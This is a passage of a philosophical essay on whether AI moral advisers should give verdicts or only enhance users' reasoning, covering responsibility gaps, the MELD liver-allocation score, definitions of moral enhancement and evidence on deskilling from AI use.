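The best reply to this example is that it tests the software against opinion. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, points out that moral advice lacks the kind of benchmark other tasks have, because people hold different moral views and there is no agreed truth to check the answers against. Developers can test a system that detects cancer, since a biopsy will usually show whether it was right. The committee's later view does not provide that kind of check, because all 500 of its judgements could reflect the same prejudice, which the software would then reproduce very accurately.

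This is a serious reason for caution, and it would apply equally to an adviser that was a moral agent, including a human one, though Adam may know his chaplain's opinions well enough to allow for them. Richter complains that AI systems rarely make their ethical assumptions explicit, and cites research by Pfeffer and colleagues which found that newer versions of ChatGPT give mostly utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Such a leaning could decide Adam's case, which sets one man's life against three others, without Adam ever knowing about it.

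### Richter on responsibility and deference

Richter also argues from responsibility, but to a weaker conclusion. He adopts the philosopher Peter Singer's list of what moral expertise involves: gathering information, judging what is relevant, combining it with a basic moral position, and eliminating bias. He thinks AI systems might help with these tasks, but he argues that because they "cannot bear the burden of responsibility", people should not easily defer to them in moral judgements.

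The word "easily" allows Adam to defer if he has a good enough reason. Richter is also writing about what to believe, whereas premise 2 is about who may decide, and responsibility is less obviously relevant to belief. Sailors defer to tide tables with their lives at stake, although a tide table cannot bear responsibility either. Being unable to blame the app does not make its judgement any less likely to be correct.

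At least two arguments could supply the missing step. The first is that people who will have to answer for bad advice have a motive to be careful, and an adviser that cannot be responsible has no such motive of its own. This is a fair point about a stranger's advice, but it is less clear how far it applies to software, whose developers can have the motive and do the checking. The second is that if Adam alone will bear responsibility for the choice, he has more reason to examine the advice before he relies on it. This fits the word "easily" well, but it is a reason for him to check a verdict, which he can't do if the designers have forbidden the system to give one.

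### Coins, lotteries and livers

Any defence of premise 2 has to account for the fact that people already let some grave matters depend on things that are not agents. Danaher mentions a doctor who can save only one of two patients, equal in every relevant respect, and who flips a coin to choose. Nobody thinks the coin is responsible for the other patient's death, yet many people would consider the flip fairer than letting the doctor pick, since she might favour a patient who reminds her of her brother. Governments have used lotteries too. In December 1969, the United States drew birth dates to set the order in which it would draft young men during the Vietnam War.

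A defender of premise 2 could say that the coin decides nothing, and that the doctor decided to use it and is responsible for that. This is reasonable, but the same description fits software. If a hospital adopts a system that stops treatment when certain conditions hold, we can say that the hospital decided to use the system and is responsible for that. Premise 2 would then never forbid delegation, because some person would always have chosen the procedure.

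One could also reply that a coin is suitable only when the reasons on each side are equally good or there is no time to compare them. The two sides in Adam's case are not obviously equal, and his relatives would have good reason to be appalled if he decided by tossing a coin. But institutions also use procedures that weigh the reasons, and the results determine whether patients live or die.

The scoring of liver patients is a good example. In 2002 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American system for allocating organs, began to rank most adults waiting for a liver by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease). The score estimates how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. In its original form it used three blood tests:

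MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Creatinine rises when the kidneys are failing, bilirubin rises when the liver does not clear waste properly, and a high INR means the blood clots slowly. Suppose two patients both have a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.5, but the first has a creatinine of 2.0 and the second 1.0. The first patient's score is 6.63 + 4.15 + 4.54 + 6.43 = 21.75, which rounds to 22. The second patient's creatinine term is zero, because ln(1) = 0, so that patient's score is 15. If a suitable liver becomes available and everything else is equal, the first patient has priority.

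Other factors, such as blood group and distance, also affect the order, and a surgeon can turn down an organ. But the formula still embodies a contestable moral choice to give priority to the sickest patients over, for example, the youngest or those who would gain the most years of life. The staff who apply it do not reconsider that choice each time a liver becomes available. The formula cannot bear responsibility if the patient with a score of 15 dies waiting.

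### Rules that people set in advance

Defenders of the enhancement-only view can reply that people made the important decisions when they adopted the formula. A committee chose the blood tests and the weights, the network published them, and anyone with the laboratory results can repeat the calculation. On this view, the formula applies a human decision to many patients, while an AI adviser makes a new decision.

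Women tend to have lower creatinine than men because on average they have less muscle, so the score's original formula made many women look less ill than they were. Researchers could trace the problem to a particular term because the terms were public. In 2023 the network adopted a revised version which, among other changes, gives women an extra 1.33 points. That change took 21 years, so a formula that everyone can read may still treat people unfairly for a long time.

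If we accept this reply, premise 2 needs to say that people may hand a moral decision either to something that can bear responsibility or to a procedure that responsible people have set in advance and can inspect. This version seems more defensible than the original, but some artificial moral advisers would meet its conditions. For example, Savulescu and Maslen's weighted score is simpler than MELD, and Adam could see exactly which of his own weights produced the recommendation.

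A general chatbot does much worse, because its developers can test it on thousands of cases but cannot work through its calculations the way a nurse could check a MELD score. The reasons it gives Adam may also not be what produced its answer. So the amended premise supports keeping decisions away from opaque systems, but not a general rule against verdicts. A transparent system could give verdicts, and an opaque one could mislead Adam even if it only asked questions.

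The comparison may still seem to miss something about Adam, because the network has to treat thousands of strangers alike, while he has to decide about one man whom he loves. Sparrow's claim that a dilemma belongs to a particular person would explain why this difference seems to matter. But then delegation is wrong because the choice is personal, and it would be just as wrong for Adam to hand the choice to a friend who was willing to take the blame.

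### If the user is responsible anyway

Now suppose that Adam obeys the app without thinking. According to Constantinescu and colleagues, he is fully responsible for what happens to his father. If so, his responsibility is the same whether he deliberates for a week or for ten seconds, and it is puzzling what the restriction is meant to protect.

One answer is that people may stop feeling responsible even though they still are. Constantinescu and colleagues cite a warning by Cave and colleagues that people who rely on moral machines may feel "off the hook" and become less willing to take responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a more deliberate form of this, "agency laundering", in which people obscure their own responsibility by using a technology or process to take some action. This keeps others from demanding an account when things go badly.

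Suppose a hospital manager wants to close a ward, buys software that recommends closing it, and then tells the patients' families that the algorithm decided. Telling them this would be wrong even if closing the ward was the right decision. Limiting the software to information would hardly prevent it, because the manager could still say that the figures left no choice. Requiring the manager to sign the decision and explain it in person would be more effective, and would work whether or not the software had made a recommendation.

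Insisting that the user is always fully responsible is also risky. Danaher reports Elish's argument that autonomous driving systems can create "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the person using an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure even though other people designed the system and controlled how it worked. If Adam's app had a fault that made it overstate his father's chance of dying, it would be unfair to blame Adam alone just because he acted last.

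The alternative is that Adam is not fully responsible when he obeys. Constantinescu and colleagues' conditions allow for this, because on their view someone whom the app has misinformed knows less about his situation and is therefore less responsible. Bharosa and van den Hoven also observe that algorithmic decision-making can undermine the moral agency, freedom, control and knowledge that individuals need if others are to hold them responsible. These are close to the four conditions that the adviser fails. An adviser that cannot be responsible might therefore make its user less responsible too, so its failure to meet the conditions doesn't guarantee that some human meets them.

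This second possibility gives the restriction a clearer purpose, which is to prevent harms that no one can fittingly answer for. Defenders of the restriction would need to show that such harms occur and are bad enough to justify it.

### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. As Danaher explains it, people normally trace a machine's errors to whoever designed, owned or controlled it, because those people determine how it operates. Matthias argued that this no longer works well for machines that learn from experience, since nobody has specifically programmed what they do. He thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and their conveniences, and accepting that they would sometimes do things no one was responsible for.

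In 2007 Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons, arguing that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing. He concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody could be responsible for the deaths they cause. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre limits this worry to fewer cases. If programmers train a weapon in a way that rewards killing civilians, and officers knowingly deploy it, they are all responsible for the resulting war crimes. A gap in responsibility is most plausible when the people who deploy the weapon do not know that it could commit a crime.

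Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) use Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap occurs when a minimal agent does something, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A minimal agent can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for what it does.

By this definition, a responsibility gap requires an act by a minimal agent that nobody answers for. Constantinescu and colleagues' adviser cannot create one, because they deny that it is an agent of any kind. But if the app misled Adam through no fault of his, and its makers had taken every reasonable precaution, Zack's family might still have no one they could fittingly blame, even if the definition doesn't count this as a responsibility gap.

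Blame is also only part of what can go missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of gap. We can illustrate them with a public hospital whose system stops Zack's treatment unless somebody objects:

- In a culpability gap, Zack dies because of a mistaken recommendation and nobody deserves blame for it.
- In a moral accountability gap, the doctors cannot explain to Adam, or even to themselves, why the treatment ended.
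- In a public accountability gap, the hospital cannot give citizens a proper explanation of how it makes such decisions.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and run the system are not aware of their duty to prevent deaths like this one, or are not able or motivated to fulfil it.

These gaps call for different remedies. A hospital could reduce the gaps in explanation by using a formula like MELD, even if no one would be to blame for a particular death. It could reduce the gap in active responsibility by assigning named people to monitor the system. Limiting the software to questions and information is another option, and it might help with some of these problems. But an adviser that gives a verdict with clear reasons may leave doctors better able to explain their decisions than one that gives them a hundred facts.

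Daniel Tigard denies that there are responsibility gaps. In Danaher's summary, he argues that if we can trace a harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame either, then nobody is responsible and it is a mistake to demand that someone be. Nobody thinks there is a responsibility gap when lightning kills a walker.

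The tracing argument is fairly strong. Munch and colleagues compare it to drunk driving, where the driver may have had no control when he crashed but did when he started drinking. A hospital that installs a system it has hardly tested is in much the same position. But tracing works less well when people have been careful. A hospital that tested the system carefully may be responsible for adopting it without being fully responsible for every recommendation it produces over the next five years.

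The comparison with lightning is less convincing for cases like these. People built the hospital's system to do a job that doctors used to do, and Adam could have asked a doctor to answer for her decision. He does not seem mistaken to feel that he has lost something. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think that this debate largely repeats older disagreements about the reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude towards those who treat us badly or well. If being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment, Adam's resentment may be misplaced, as Tigard thinks. But if asking for and giving an account has value of its own, its absence could be a loss even when nobody deserves resentment.

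### Danaher on tragic choices

Most people who believe in responsibility gaps want to close them. Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome them, because some moral choices are tragic. A choice is tragic, in his sense, when two obligations or values conflict so that no decision can satisfy both, and the one the person gives up still has a moral claim on them.

Danaher's example is a doctor who can save either a patient of 80 or a patient of 50. Some philosophers deny that her obligations really conflict, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others think she can resolve the conflict by working out which choice saves more years of healthy life. Danaher replies with a comparison from Bernard Williams. A man who believes he married on a Friday loses that belief when he finds out it was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses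 Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicting desires, so the doctor will still feel that she failed the patient she let die. Danaher adds that it is enough for his purposes if the choice seems tragic to her, or if she can't be certain that it isn't.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with moral conflict. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict (illusionism), let someone or something else choose (delegation), or make the choice and live with the consequences (responsibilisation). All three have drawbacks. Delegating to other people, for instance, may only move the suffering to them. Social media companies do this when they pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine can take over a choice without suffering in this way, so Danaher thinks it can sometimes make delegation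 less harmful.

Danaher does not think delegating to machines is always good, and he accepts that some systems make tragic choices more burdensome. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work, notes that he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability, so a hospital might still owe compensation for a death.

Adam's choice is plausibly tragic, because whatever he does, he will fail either his father or three strangers. In Sparrow's telling, Adam looks shallow because he sleeps well after following the app, but on Danaher's account, a night's sleep might benefit a man with no good option.

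This benefit depends on the app reducing Adam's responsibility, which Constantinescu and colleagues deny it does. If he is still fully responsible after following the app, he sleeps well because he falsely believes otherwise. He would be practising what Danaher calls illusionism while thinking that he had delegated. Danaher recognises that his argument needs real responsibility gaps, and says that people gain the advantage only if they accept some of them. An app that gives Adam a verdict and waits for his consent may not create one. The argument therefore works better for a hospital system that makes the choice for him than for an adviser.

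If a tragic choice leaves a claim unsatisfied, the person who had that claim may be owed an apology or an explanation. The families of the three patients could reasonably want to hear from someone who had thought about them. Delegating the choice to a machine spares the person who would have made it, but it may deprive the people who lose of an apology or explanation from a human being troubled by the choice.

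### Is it better if nobody is responsible?

Munch and colleagues go further than Danaher. They think there is a reason to welcome responsibility gaps even when the choice is not tragic and nobody would feel bad about it. They imagine a government that has to decide whether officials or an AI system will process applications for financial aid. The two are about equally accurate and make the same kinds of error. Either way, some applicants will not get money they are entitled to. But if officials make the decisions, some of them will also be responsible for wronging those applicants, which is a further bad thing.

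Munch and colleagues follow the philosopher Victor Tadros in holding that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. They think it is bad partly because of its effects, such as punishment and guilt, but also in itself. They defend the second claim with another invented case. A parent learns that their daughter Anna and another young woman, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who only defended herself, but nobody will ever find out who attacked whom. Munch and colleagues think the parent should still hope, for Anna's sake, that she was not the attacker. If so, wrongdoing can make a life go worse even when it has no further consequences.

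This judgement is plausible about Anna, but it less clearly applies to the officials. The attacker did something vicious, while an official who overlooks a payslip has usually just made a mistake. If the mistake was reasonable, the official has an excuse, and there may be no responsibility for wrongdoing for the AI system to remove. If it was careless, the AI system could remove that responsibility, but the government could also give the officials more time and better training. The argument is strongest for people who would knowingly do wrong. Munch and colleagues discuss two racist recruiters who reject black applicants, but the main reason to replace those two is surely the harm to the applicants.

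One objection is that officials who decide correctly are responsible for doing something good, and automation would remove that responsibility too. Munch and colleagues answer that wrongdoing may count for more than doing good. Suppose a correct decision about a job application is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. Someone who makes two correct decisions scores 20, as does someone who makes three correct decisions and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice (30 − 10). They think most people would rather be the first person, which suggests that equal weights are mistaken. But their example again relies on prejudice. If the fourth decision had been an honest error, it would be much less obvious that the first person had done better.

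They claim only that responsibility gaps have something in their favour, which other considerations may outweigh. They also accept that replacing doctors with machines to protect the doctors from becoming wrongdoers could be objectionably paternalistic. Their argument gives Adam a modest reason to let something else choose. As with Danaher's argument, he benefits only if the responsibility really goes away, and it doesn't when an adviser leaves the final step to him.

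### Whether a good adviser makes its user more responsible

Constantinescu and colleagues instead recommend an adviser that increases its user's responsibility, which they think good advice can do. They quote Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", so Adam can become more responsible without anyone else becoming less so.

Suppose Maria and Tom each have a mother who is unconscious after a stroke, and each refuses an operation for her, partly because they dread years of caring for a disabled parent. Suppose also that both are wrong to refuse, because their mothers had a good chance of recovery and would have wanted to take it. Maria used an AI adviser. She found out from it that six in ten patients in her mother's condition learn to speak again, and its question about what her mother would have wanted reminded her of a conversation they once had. Tom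 had only a hurried talk with a doctor and came away believing that recovery was almost impossible.

Maria and Tom both caused the outcome, and nobody forced either of them. But Maria knew what she was giving up on her mother's behalf, and Tom did not. She meets the conditions of knowledge and deliberation more fully, so she is more to blame for the same choice. By the same reasoning, she would deserve more praise if both had approved the operation.

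The difference between them depends on why Tom knew so little. If he had the same adviser on his phone and avoided it because he did not want to hear that his mother might recover, he is like Aristotle's drunk and may be no less blameworthy than Maria. As advisers become common, fewer people will be able to say they had no way of finding out. Constantinescu and colleagues' comparison of users and non-users is therefore clearest when the non-users had no access to an adviser or no reason to think they needed one.

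The claim also depends on the adviser being right. If it had wrongly told Maria that only one patient in a hundred recovers, and she had good reason to trust it, she would have an excuse that she would not have had if she had known the truth and never asked. So the claim holds for good advisers, but a bad one can reduce its user's responsibility even if it never gives a verdict.

If Munch and colleagues are right that responsibility for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, Maria's adviser has left her worse off in one respect than Tom. But a good adviser should also make wrong choices less common. Suppose that people without an adviser choose wrongly three times in ten, and their blame each time is 1. People with an adviser choose wrongly one time in ten, but their blame is 2 because they knew better. The average blame per decision falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If the adviser only reduced wrong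 choices to two in ten, the average would rise to 0.4, but fewer patients would suffer, and most people would think the patients matter more than the added blame.

None of this is a reason against letting the adviser give a verdict. If it had also told Maria that she ought to approve the operation, she would have had even less excuse for refusing. If it had told her to refuse, and she had trusted it for good reason, this might excuse her in part, as a doctor's bad advice would. But she would still have known about the six patients in ten. An instruction to refuse, with no figures or reasons, would have added little to her knowledge.

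## What counts as morally improving a person

Suppose the adviser had told Maria to approve the operation, without giving a reason, and she had done as it said. Her mother would have had the treatment she wanted, and Maria would have made the right choice. Whether the adviser would also have made Maria morally better depends on what counts as moral enhancement. *On defining moral enhancement* (Raus, Focquaert, Schermer and colleagues, 2014) surveyed the definitions in use and found that the same intervention could be a moral enhancement on one definition and not on another. A more recent review by Iltis and colleagues, described in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, found that terms and concepts still vary widely.

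The definition matters because, if obeying an adviser can count as moral enhancement, the enhancement-only view permits the obedience its supporters want to exclude. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes motivational, cognitive and behavioural improvement. Philosophers wrote most of these definitions with drugs and brain stimulation in mind, so we have to work out what the definitions imply for advice.

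### Better motives

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, defines moral enhancement in terms of motives, by which he means the mental or neural states and processes that make a person act unless an opposing motive stops them. On his account, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had. He does not claim that she will behave better or have a better character.

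For Douglas, a change can count as moral enhancement even if it fails. He wants people to be able to tell in advance whether something is an enhancement, so he requires only a reasonable expectation that it will work. The philosopher John Harris instead defines enhancements by their effects. Raus and colleagues observe that such a definition can make moral enhancement look safer than it is. An adviser that left its users more callous would not count as an enhancer, so nobody could cite it as a case of moral enhancement going wrong.

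Douglas thinks that weakening certain emotions, such as an aversion to a racial group, would improve many people's motives. In one of his examples, a neo-Nazi goes to an antisemitic rally, is unexpectedly sickened by the other protesters and impressed by the Jewish onlookers, and leaves hating Jews much less. His motives have improved, although he went for a racist reason and nobody persuaded him by argument.

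If motives can improve in this way, an adviser that gives bare verdicts might improve them too. A shopper who buys the eggs an app recommends every week may gradually come to care about hens. A Socratic adviser that made Adam better at arguing but no more concerned about anyone would not be an enhancer. Douglas's account therefore distinguishes advisers by how their advice affects users' motives, not by whether they give verdicts or only ask questions. We can find out those effects only by studying users.

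Persson and Savulescu have a slightly different version, in which a moral enhancer must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what that person believes is morally right. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai quote it in *Rage against the authority machines*. This definition suits an adviser that reminds people of their own principles, but it does little for Klincewicz's John, who sees an officer abuse a Chinese man and believes he has no duty to report it. Making John more determined to do what he thinks is right wouldn't lead him to report the officer, because he would first need better beliefs about his duty.

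### Better reasoning

In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) look for ways of thinking that should help judges, jurors, officials and members of ethics committees reach correct moral conclusions more often, without deciding beforehand which conclusions are correct. They adapt John Rawls's early account of what makes someone a competent judge and arrive at six capacities: logical competence, a clear understanding of moral concepts, competence with facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy and the avoidance of bias.

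For example, a voter might believe that all corrupt politicians should be punished, that her favourite politician is slightly corrupt, and that he should not be punished because he does so much good. These beliefs cannot all be true. Logical competence helps her notice this, and openness makes her willing to give one of them up, without anyone having to tell her which.

Several of these capacities would help Adam. An adviser could correct his idea of the prognosis, or help him imagine how Zack would experience ten years with a disability. Bias is harder to correct. Schaefer and Savulescu define it as taking account of factors irrelevant to the judgement. A strict utilitarian might say that Adam's love for his father is irrelevant to who should live, while most sons would say it matters a great deal. An adviser could not correct Adam's "bias" without taking a side in the dispute he is trying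 to settle.

For contested cases, Schaefer and Savulescu suggest a narrower definition of bias, on which a factor biases people only if they themselves think it is irrelevant. This definition allows Adam to favour his father. It also means that a thoroughgoing racist who sincerely thinks race matters does not count as biased, though Schaefer and Savulescu expect such people to be rare.

Schaefer and Savulescu also consider the objection that better reasoning from bad premises can lead to worse conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to return his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but sympathy stops him. If Huck had been more logical, he might have turned Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu answer that the other capacities would have helped, because Huck's belief depended on false claims about black people and a failure to consider what slavery would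 be like for Jim. They add that even someone who gives up one of two inconsistent beliefs at random no longer holds two beliefs that can't both be right. Better logic would do harm overall only if people systematically kept the worse belief, and Schaefer and Savulescu see no good reason to expect that.

On this account, an adviser enhances its users if it strengthens these capacities. Facts and questions can strengthen them, as can a verdict with reasons the user has to examine. Obeying a verdict without reasons hardly exercises any of them. But Schaefer and Savulescu value the capacities because society needs fair sentences and just laws. If judges reached fair sentences more often by obeying software than by improving their reasoning, the software would meet that need better, even though the judges had not improved.

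### Better conduct

On some definitions, better conduct is enough to count as moral improvement. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, for instance, describes moral enhancement as improving moral or social behaviour. Raus and colleagues imagine a man in prison for abusing a child who still sees nothing wrong in what he did. Against his will, surgeons implant a chip that will stop him from doing it again. On a definition based on conduct, they have morally enhanced him, whether or not anyone was entitled to do it.

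Raus and colleagues sort interventions by whether they change how people reflect, how they act, or both. Applied to Adam, and assuming that there is a right choice for him to make, their scheme looks like this:

| | Adam acts as before | Adam acts better |
|---|---|---|
| **He reasons as before** | The adviser has no effect | He obeys a correct verdict without asking why |
| **He reasons better** | He sees what he ought to do but cannot bring himself to do it | He works out what he ought to do and does it |

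Under definitions based on conduct, both cases in the right-hand column count as enhancement, including simple obedience. Under definitions based on reasoning, both cases in the bottom row count, including the one where Adam does nothing differently. In some passages, Harris seems to accept only the bottom right-hand case, because he says moral enhancement must both make good actions more likely and include an understanding of right and wrong. A Socratic adviser might not meet this standard, because it could improve Adam's thinking for months without changing anything he does.

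Harris also thinks that people must keep the "freedom to fall", the freedom to do wrong. His main target is the God Machine, an imaginary computer described by Savulescu and Persson. It monitors everyone's intentions, and when someone forms the intention to commit murder or rape, it changes that intention. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything could be a moral enhancement if it prevented people from choosing for themselves to try to be good. Raus and colleagues note that Savulescu and Persson partly agree with him. They accept that the machine's interventions are probably not moral enhancements of the people concerned, and defend the machine mainly on the grounds that it would prevent harm.

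People who obey an adviser still have this freedom, since Adam can always ignore the app. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, thinks moral improvement requires more. He argues that people are autonomous when they act on values they have considered and accepted as their own, and have the resolve to live by them. People who only have to obey a machine whose moral principles come from its designer are passive, and their reasons for acting well come from outside. Lara concludes that no such machine can morally enhance anyone. His argument applies less clearly to advice built on values the user chose, and Adam might reasonably say that consulting the app was his own considered way of living up to his values.

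Raus and colleagues point out that people's definitions of moral enhancement tend to follow their moral theories. Some utilitarians may be satisfied with control over behaviour, while virtue ethicists usually want the person to take an active part in becoming better. A defender of the enhancement-only view can't just assert that obeying an AI adviser isn't enhancement, because a utilitarian could define enhancement as control over behaviour and keep obeying.

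### Taking the adviser away

Landes and colleagues adopt the definition based on motives. As a practical test of whether an adviser has improved someone, they suggest taking the adviser away, which they call "decoupling", and seeing whether the person still does the right thing. In their view, people who have only followed advice will go back to how they were, because they never learned why the advice was right.

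Erler and Müller (2023), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, describe a similar distinction between enhancements and useful tools. A calculator gives people the right product of two large numbers without making them better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller use the wider term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves people's decisions, whether or not it changes their abilities. An adviser that Maria merely obeyed would augment her decisions without enhancing her.

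A fair withdrawal test would have to include unfamiliar cases. A shopper who has bought the same recommended eggs 200 times will probably keep buying them out of habit when the app stops working, and so pass the test for eggs, but she may have no idea which fish to buy. The test should also apply to Socratic advisers. If Adam reasons well only when something prompts him with questions, he will do no better without the prompts than someone who has lost an app that gave answers.

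An adviser can also fail to improve a person without making her worse. If Maria judges as well after losing the adviser as she did before she had it, it did her no lasting good and no harm, and she may have treated other people better for the several years she used it. The test shows that the benefit was temporary, which is a weak reason to refuse it unless using the adviser damaged her own judgement.

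People can lose their trust in an adviser as well as their access to it. Landes and colleagues note that deference is about what sustains a belief as well as how a person came to hold it. Suppose Adam believes withholding treatment is not killing, but only because the app told him so. We can call this belief offloading, because he has relied on the app for a belief as well as a decision. If he finds out that a hospital chain paid the developers, he loses his grounds for this belief and for everything else he accepted on the app's word. If he had worked the point out for himself with the app's help, he could keep the belief even after he stopped trusting the app.

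### The deskilling argument

The main reason to expect that advisers will damage people's judgement comes from Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. She starts from the history of work, where automation reduced the value of skills that machinists and artisans had built up over years, while creating a need for new skills elsewhere. She thinks that something similar could happen to moral skills. Applied to moral advisers, the argument is roughly this:

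1. People acquire moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation, by using them repeatedly in suitable conditions.
2. When technology makes moral judgements for people, they have fewer occasions to use these skills.
3. With too little practice, people lose the skills or never acquire them.
4. Practical wisdom and a virtuous character depend on these skills.
5. So technology that makes moral judgements for people can leave them less wise and less virtuous.

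Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, thinks people will lose moral skills as they delegate decisions to AI unless they make an effort to keep them. Vallor is less definite. She calls technology's effects on these skills ambiguous and sees a large, mostly unused potential for it to improve them, but doubts that market and cultural forces currently favour that outcome.

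How much practice people lose by using an app depends on which decisions they hand over. Adam will probably decide only once whether his father should live, so he loses almost no practice if he leaves that decision to an app. He would lose much more by asking it every day whether to tell a colleague the truth or how to divide the chores with his sister. People learn to judge by making small choices like these, yet many readers would worry less about an app making them than about it making the decision on the ward. The deskilling argument is therefore strongest for the decisions with the lowest stakes. It applies to Zack only indirectly, because a man who had always asked an app about small things might be less able to decide about a large one.

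Keeping a person formally in charge may not be enough to improve them morally. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers could lose moral skills even with a human "on the loop", supervising an automated system and able to step in. This is a problem for Giubilini and Savulescu's position, because a user who approves 50 verdicts in a row has formally made 50 decisions but had very little practice in judging.

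Socratic advisers may not provide enough practice either. Richter argues that people develop critical judgement by meeting resistance from others, such as good friends and teachers, whereas chatbots tend to affirm what their users already think. A chatbot that asked Adam searching questions and then praised each of his answers would give him little resistance.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by preventing individuals from developing good traits. If a hospital stopped holding case meetings because it had bought an AI adviser, its doctors might each be as perceptive as ever but have no chance to correct one another.

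### What researchers have measured

A research team at the Australian National University (ANU) has planned a study of moral deskilling. ANU's *TWCF Project Description* says the technology is too new and powerful for anyone to wait for a longitudinal study, and proposes philosophical analysis and social psychology experiments instead. Researchers in other fields have begun to measure how using AI affects people's skills.

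The closest evidence on losing an existing skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software that points out possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

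Experiments on learning can rule out more of these alternatives. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answers did 127% better in practice, and about as well on the exam as students who never had AI.

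In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code.

None of these three studies measured moral skill, but they make it more plausible that people can lose a skill, or fail to acquire it, when software does the work, and that the effect depends on how they use the software. The Turkish study also gives supporters of Socratic advisers a reason for caution. The tutor that held back answers prevented the harm, but it did not make students better at mathematics than ordinary practice did.

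Researchers running a similar study of moral skill would have trouble deciding which answers are correct. A laboratory can confirm an adenoma and a teacher can mark an exam, but people disagree about what Adam should do. Researchers could avoid part of this difficulty by testing the capacities Schaefer and Savulescu describe, for instance by checking whether long-term users of an adviser still notice inconsistencies and relevant facts without it.

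### When obedience produces more right acts

Even if the deskilling argument is correct, obeying an adviser might lead to more right acts, depending on how often the adviser is available.

Without help, a woman judges rightly in 70% of cases, and she does what she judges to be right. If she obeys an adviser that is right 90% of the time, her own judgement gets worse through disuse, and she is right in only 60% of the cases that she has to judge alone. If she uses a Socratic adviser instead, her judgement improves to 80%, and it stays there whether or not the adviser is at hand. Let *p* be the proportion of cases in which an adviser is available. Her proportion of right acts is then:

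with obedience: 0.9*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.3*p*

with the Socratic adviser: 0.8

Obedience and the Socratic adviser produce the same number of right acts when *p* is two thirds. If the adviser is available half the time, obedience produces 750 right acts in every 1,000, and the Socratic adviser produces 800. If it is available 90% of the time, obedience produces 870, 70 more than the Socratic adviser. Obedience also does better than having no adviser when *p* is above one third, despite the deskilling.

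The threshold depends on these assumptions. If obedience reduced the accuracy of her own judgement to 40%, obeying would be better only if the adviser were available in more than 80% of cases. If the Socratic adviser left her accuracy at 70%, much as the hints in the Turkish experiment left students about where they would have been anyway, obeying the other adviser would be better if it were available in more than a third of cases. If the adviser she obeyed were right only 80% of the time, obeying it could never be better than using the Socratic one.

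The woman can ask the adviser about a moral question only if her phone is within reach and she notices that she is facing one. A phone is within reach far more than two thirds of the time, which seems to favour obedience, but she may not notice the question. If she makes a cruel joke without realising that it is cruel, she will not consult the adviser. Noticing such things is one of the skills that Vallor fears people will lose, so obedience itself could lower *p*. An adviser that monitored her surroundings and spoke up unprompted, as Savulescu and Maslen propose, would lessen this problem but considerably reduce her privacy.

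The cases without an adviser may also be more serious than the rest, because there is no time to consult one in an emergency. If mistakes in those cases were twice as bad, the threshold would rise from two thirds to four fifths. Someone also has to be able to tell whether the adviser is right 90% of the time. If everyone obeyed it, there might eventually be too few competent people to notice that it had got worse, and millions of users could make the same mistake at once.

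These are good reasons to preserve moral skill, at least in some people, but they all depend on the skill's effects. They could justify ethics lessons, independent checks on advisers and regular practice at deciding without advisers, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. They do not show that everyone should refuse to obey a reliable adviser. If obedience would still produce more right acts once these effects are counted, a defender of the enhancement-only view has to say that moral skill matters for its own sake.

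### Does moral skill matter for its own sake?

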